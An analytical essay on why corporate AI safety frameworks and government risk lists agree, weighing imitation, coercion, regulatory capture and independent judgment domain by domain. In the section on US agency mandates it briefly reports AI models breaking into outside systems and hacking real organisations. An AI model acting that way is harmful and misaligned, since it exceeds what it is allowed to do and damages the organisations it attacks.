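Coercion, imitation and professional norms have all shaped the risk lists. OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in its document for regulators after the EU required companies to assess it. This is coercion, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how dangerous OpenAI thinks manipulation is. Imitation explains why the AI Act repeats a missing comma from the G7's code. Professional norms can make lists alike even if nobody copied a text, because the same biosecurity specialists and model evaluators advised companies and governments.

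The political scientists Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill added another possibility in 2005, which they called independent problem-solving. Governments that face the same problem may find the same answer without communicating. Each new list would count fully as separate evidence only in this case.

The pressures seem to have changed. In 2023 officials faced a new technology and had little evidence of their own, conditions in which DiMaggio and Powell expected imitation. Coercion became more important in 2025, once the EU and California had rules that companies had to meet. A match between company and government lists in 2026 may therefore have a different cause from one in 2023, even in the same domain.

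### When does influence become capture?

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns public policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who calls capture "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition nearly every government list shows capture, because companies commented on drafts, supplied test results or signed the text.

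Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count a policy as regulatory capture only if it runs against the public interest and industry brought it about through an identifiable mechanism. A good policy that companies asked for therefore isn't capture, and neither is a bad one that officials arrived at alone. The researchers consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since regulators need technical expertise.

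They identify 15 mechanisms in five groups. The right-hand column of the table gives the closest case to each mechanism from the history of the lists. Each case resembles its mechanism, but resemblance alone doesn't make it an instance of capture.

| Group | Mechanisms | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | California's legislators narrow their cyber clause while meeting opponents' concerns |
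| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door | The first director of the US institute joins Anthropic |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | British officials use company figures on automated research |
| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Mark Zuckerberg discusses an accord with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner |
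| Indirect capture | Academic capture; capture of private regulators; public relations; media capture | Company staff co-write the research papers of 2023 |

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, research and civil society in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, excluding anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Under agenda-setting, they mention Anthropic's first framework and the White House commitments of July 2023, which some interviewees thought had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The researchers add that this is not always harmful.

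Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared rules that would be too weak, or no rules at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. These are informed opinions from a small group, and the interviews took place before California, New York or the EU had finished their rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, arguing that companies and governments are together capturing AI regulation and that policymakers should treat this as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, including breaking or stretching existing laws and governments adopting the industry's way of framing an issue.

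To test the list, the researchers read 100 news articles. They had shared 25 of these among themselves, and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, spread across 89 of the articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. In 49 articles they also found arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

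The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they had shared among themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters ones. The count also depends on the readers' judgment. Two people read each article, and at first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, said in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

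Neither study examined how catastrophic risk domains got onto government lists. The most relevant passages are about omissions. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that attention to text and image generators let policing, military and surveillance uses of AI go ignored. Birhane and colleagues say that each stage of drafting weakened the EU Code until its human rights protections were optional.

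By the stricter definition, it is hard to call it capture when a government list includes biological weapons or cyberattacks, because protecting people from either is plainly in the public interest. The September 2026 accord is a better candidate, since a chief executive drafted it and it contains no penalties and no role for government. Whether it counts as capture depends on what would have happened without it. If it displaced a binding rule, the public probably lost, but if the alternative was no agreement, it may have been a small gain.

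### Testing the four explanations

Four explanations could account for the match, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Departures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies led | Company texts come first | Governments reuse phrases from company frameworks | Governments drop what companies drop | Governments rely on company results |
| Governments led | Government texts come first | Companies reuse phrases from laws or agencies | Companies change their lists when the law changes | Companies rely on government expertise |
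| Common source | Both follow a third party, in either order | Both reuse the third party's phrases | Both lists change when the source changes | Both cite the same outside studies |
| Separate conclusions | No fixed order | The same subjects in different words | Each body goes its own way when its own evidence points there | Each body has tests that could have come out differently |

A body judges independently if it would have reached the same conclusion even if the others had concluded otherwise. The strongest test is therefore what a government does when a company changes its mind, because that comes close to an experiment. Timing is the weakest test, because companies and officials were talking to each other before either had published much.

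| Domain | Timing | Wording | Departures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Governments led on weapons, companies on chatbots | Common source | No test yet | Common source in 2023, partly separate since |
| Cyberattack | Governments led | Governments led | Separate conclusions | Separate conclusions |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Governments led | Governments led | Separate conclusions, or habit | Governments led |
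| Loss of control | Common source | Common source | Separate conclusions | Common source until 2026, more mixed since |
| AI R&D | Companies led, with older ideas | No clear trail | Governments mostly did not follow | Companies led |
| Manipulation | Undecided | Governments led from 2025 | Separate conclusions | Separate conclusions in Britain |

**Biological and chemical weapons.** No leading developer has dropped this domain, so nobody knows what a government would do if one did. The domain has survived changes of government in Washington and London, which suggests that officials have their own reasons for keeping it, but the companies' lists never gave them a reason to reconsider. The evidence behind the listing is more informative. In 2023 both sides relied on a few biosecurity specialists and some small studies. By 2025 the British institute had run a trial with novices that could have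 found that using a model didn't help, as several earlier trials had. Goldman's condition requires a check like this, which could have gone against the claim.

After Anthropic removed cyberattack from its framework, the British institute continued to test the company's models for it and the American government tightened its policy. This is what we would expect if they had reached their own conclusions. But the companies could still have influenced them, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept cyberattack in their frameworks and Anthropic itself was warning the public about its models' hacking abilities. The testing is stronger evidence than the policy change, because the institute had built its tests before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

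The EU Code and both state laws cover nuclear and radiological weapons, although most of the companies compared do not, so the companies can't have led on this risk. It is less clear that legislators made a judgment about AI, because a drafter who reuses the standard term "CBRN" is in effect copying earlier laws. Governments know far more than companies about nuclear weapons, but they have published little about how much a chatbot would add to the risk.

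Companies and governments both took the loss-of-control domain from researchers, but the governments later diverged. Britain kept it, while the United States dropped it until models began breaking into outside systems. If the governments had only been copying the same source, they would have kept agreeing. The number of lists is still a poor guide to the number of judgments, because Google DeepMind reused the EU's wording and many of the other lists go back to the same few papers. Ten of the eleven texts compared earlier include the domain, but if *r* were 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two independent judgments.

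Most government lists still leave out AI R&D, so governments don't simply take whatever companies offer. Britain's change of emphasis in November 2026 looks more like company influence, although the institute was already studying the subject and may well be right about the danger. Until officials have evidence from inside the companies, their agreement with the companies adds little to what the companies have already told them.

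Manipulation is the clearest test of independent judgment. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and few other companies covered it, but the EU kept it on its list. The EU and the companies probably disagreed about what counts as severe harm, so the EU made an independent judgment about values rather than evidence. After that, the EU influenced the companies more than they influenced it.

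### Do agencies simply adopt the threats that fit their mandates?

One argument against the idea that companies led governments is that security agencies adopt threats that fit their existing mandates, whoever names them. On this view, the agencies would have extended their work on biological weapons and cyberattack to AI even if no company had published a framework.

The American record fits this well. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattack stayed on the government's list after the change of administration, while loss of control and bias, which no security agency was responsible for, were dropped. Loss of control returned in 2026, largely as a security problem. Models had hacked real organisations, and the NSA and CISA helped write the guidance on such incidents.

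Nuclear weapons seem to be an exception, since no threat has an older mandate and yet the US testing centre's mandate doesn't mention them. This may reflect a division of labour, because the agency that maintains American warheads has tested models for nuclear risks itself. Britain is harder to explain, because it kept loss of control on its list although no older agency dealt with that risk. Someone defending the reply could answer that ministers created an agency to deal with it in 2023, and that its staff then had a mandate to protect. But this makes the argument too easy, because almost any risk that stays on a list will match some agency's job.

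The reply shows that governments didn't copy the companies, but not that they weighed the evidence about AI. If an agency would have listed AI-enabled cyberattack whether or not models helped attackers, its listing would be no evidence of whether they do. The agency would be following its mandate as Goldman's follower follows the guru.

Such an agency meets only half the definition of independent judgment. It would have reached its conclusion whatever the companies thought, but it did not base that conclusion on its own evidence about AI. The British tests have since provided the missing evidence for cyberattack, but only part of it for biological weapons.

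### Whether a domain belongs, and what may be missing

If government testers found that a danger was real, its category would belong on the list even if a company had invented it for commercial reasons. A ministry can also reach a mistaken view without any influence from industry. The history of a domain matters mainly when direct evidence is thin and readers have to rely on the number of bodies that agree, as is still the case for automated AI research and the worst forms of loss of control.

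Agreement gives almost no help with the separate question of whether companies caused something to be left out, because a danger that everyone missed produces no disagreement. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. When all 14 are wrong together, an outsider would see unanimous advice. This happens about once in 20 million cases if the advisers are independent, about once in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 at 0.5. (The simulation applies the correlation to a hidden variable behind each answer, so its values don't correspond exactly to *r* in the formula.)

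Companies raised automated AI research as a risk, even though this could lead to heavy restrictions on their own laboratories, and governments mostly left it out. This is evidence against the idea that companies kept inconvenient risks off the lists.

Other omissions suit the companies better. The international expert report that California used also covered job losses and market concentration, and China's second framework covers employment. Market concentration is the most suspicious omission, because the leading developers' own success would cause it. But competition authorities and labour ministries already deal with these subjects, and testers could find neither problem by examining a model before release.

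That last point suggests a subtler kind of influence, one that doesn't require lobbyists to ask for omissions. Frameworks depend on capability thresholds, so they favour dangers that a test can detect. OpenAI made measurability one of its criteria. When California required every large developer to have a framework, it also adopted this preference for measurable risks. The preference shaped the evidence too, because the state's experts could cite company tests only for risks that companies had tested.

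*Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023) describes a similar process in a case study of digital trade rules. Lobbyists used ideas that officials already held to develop new ways of framing the issue. Officials then adopted these framings in their research and the law, and the result looked like a consensus that left no room for other interests. It is uncertain whether the same happened with AI, because model testing also appealed to non-profits and officials who had no wish to help the industry.

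Discrimination is the best-documented case, since the EU Code's drafts show that it was demoted. Companies could have asked for the change in their separate workshops with the chairs, but no public record shows that they did. The chairs could also have decided that discrimination did not meet the Act's definition of a systemic risk.

Comparing drafts can show which risks officials removed, but not which risks nobody proposed. To find those, governments would have to search without starting from the existing categories. The EU Code comes closest to this, but it leaves the search to the companies, which mostly promised little searching of this kind in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.
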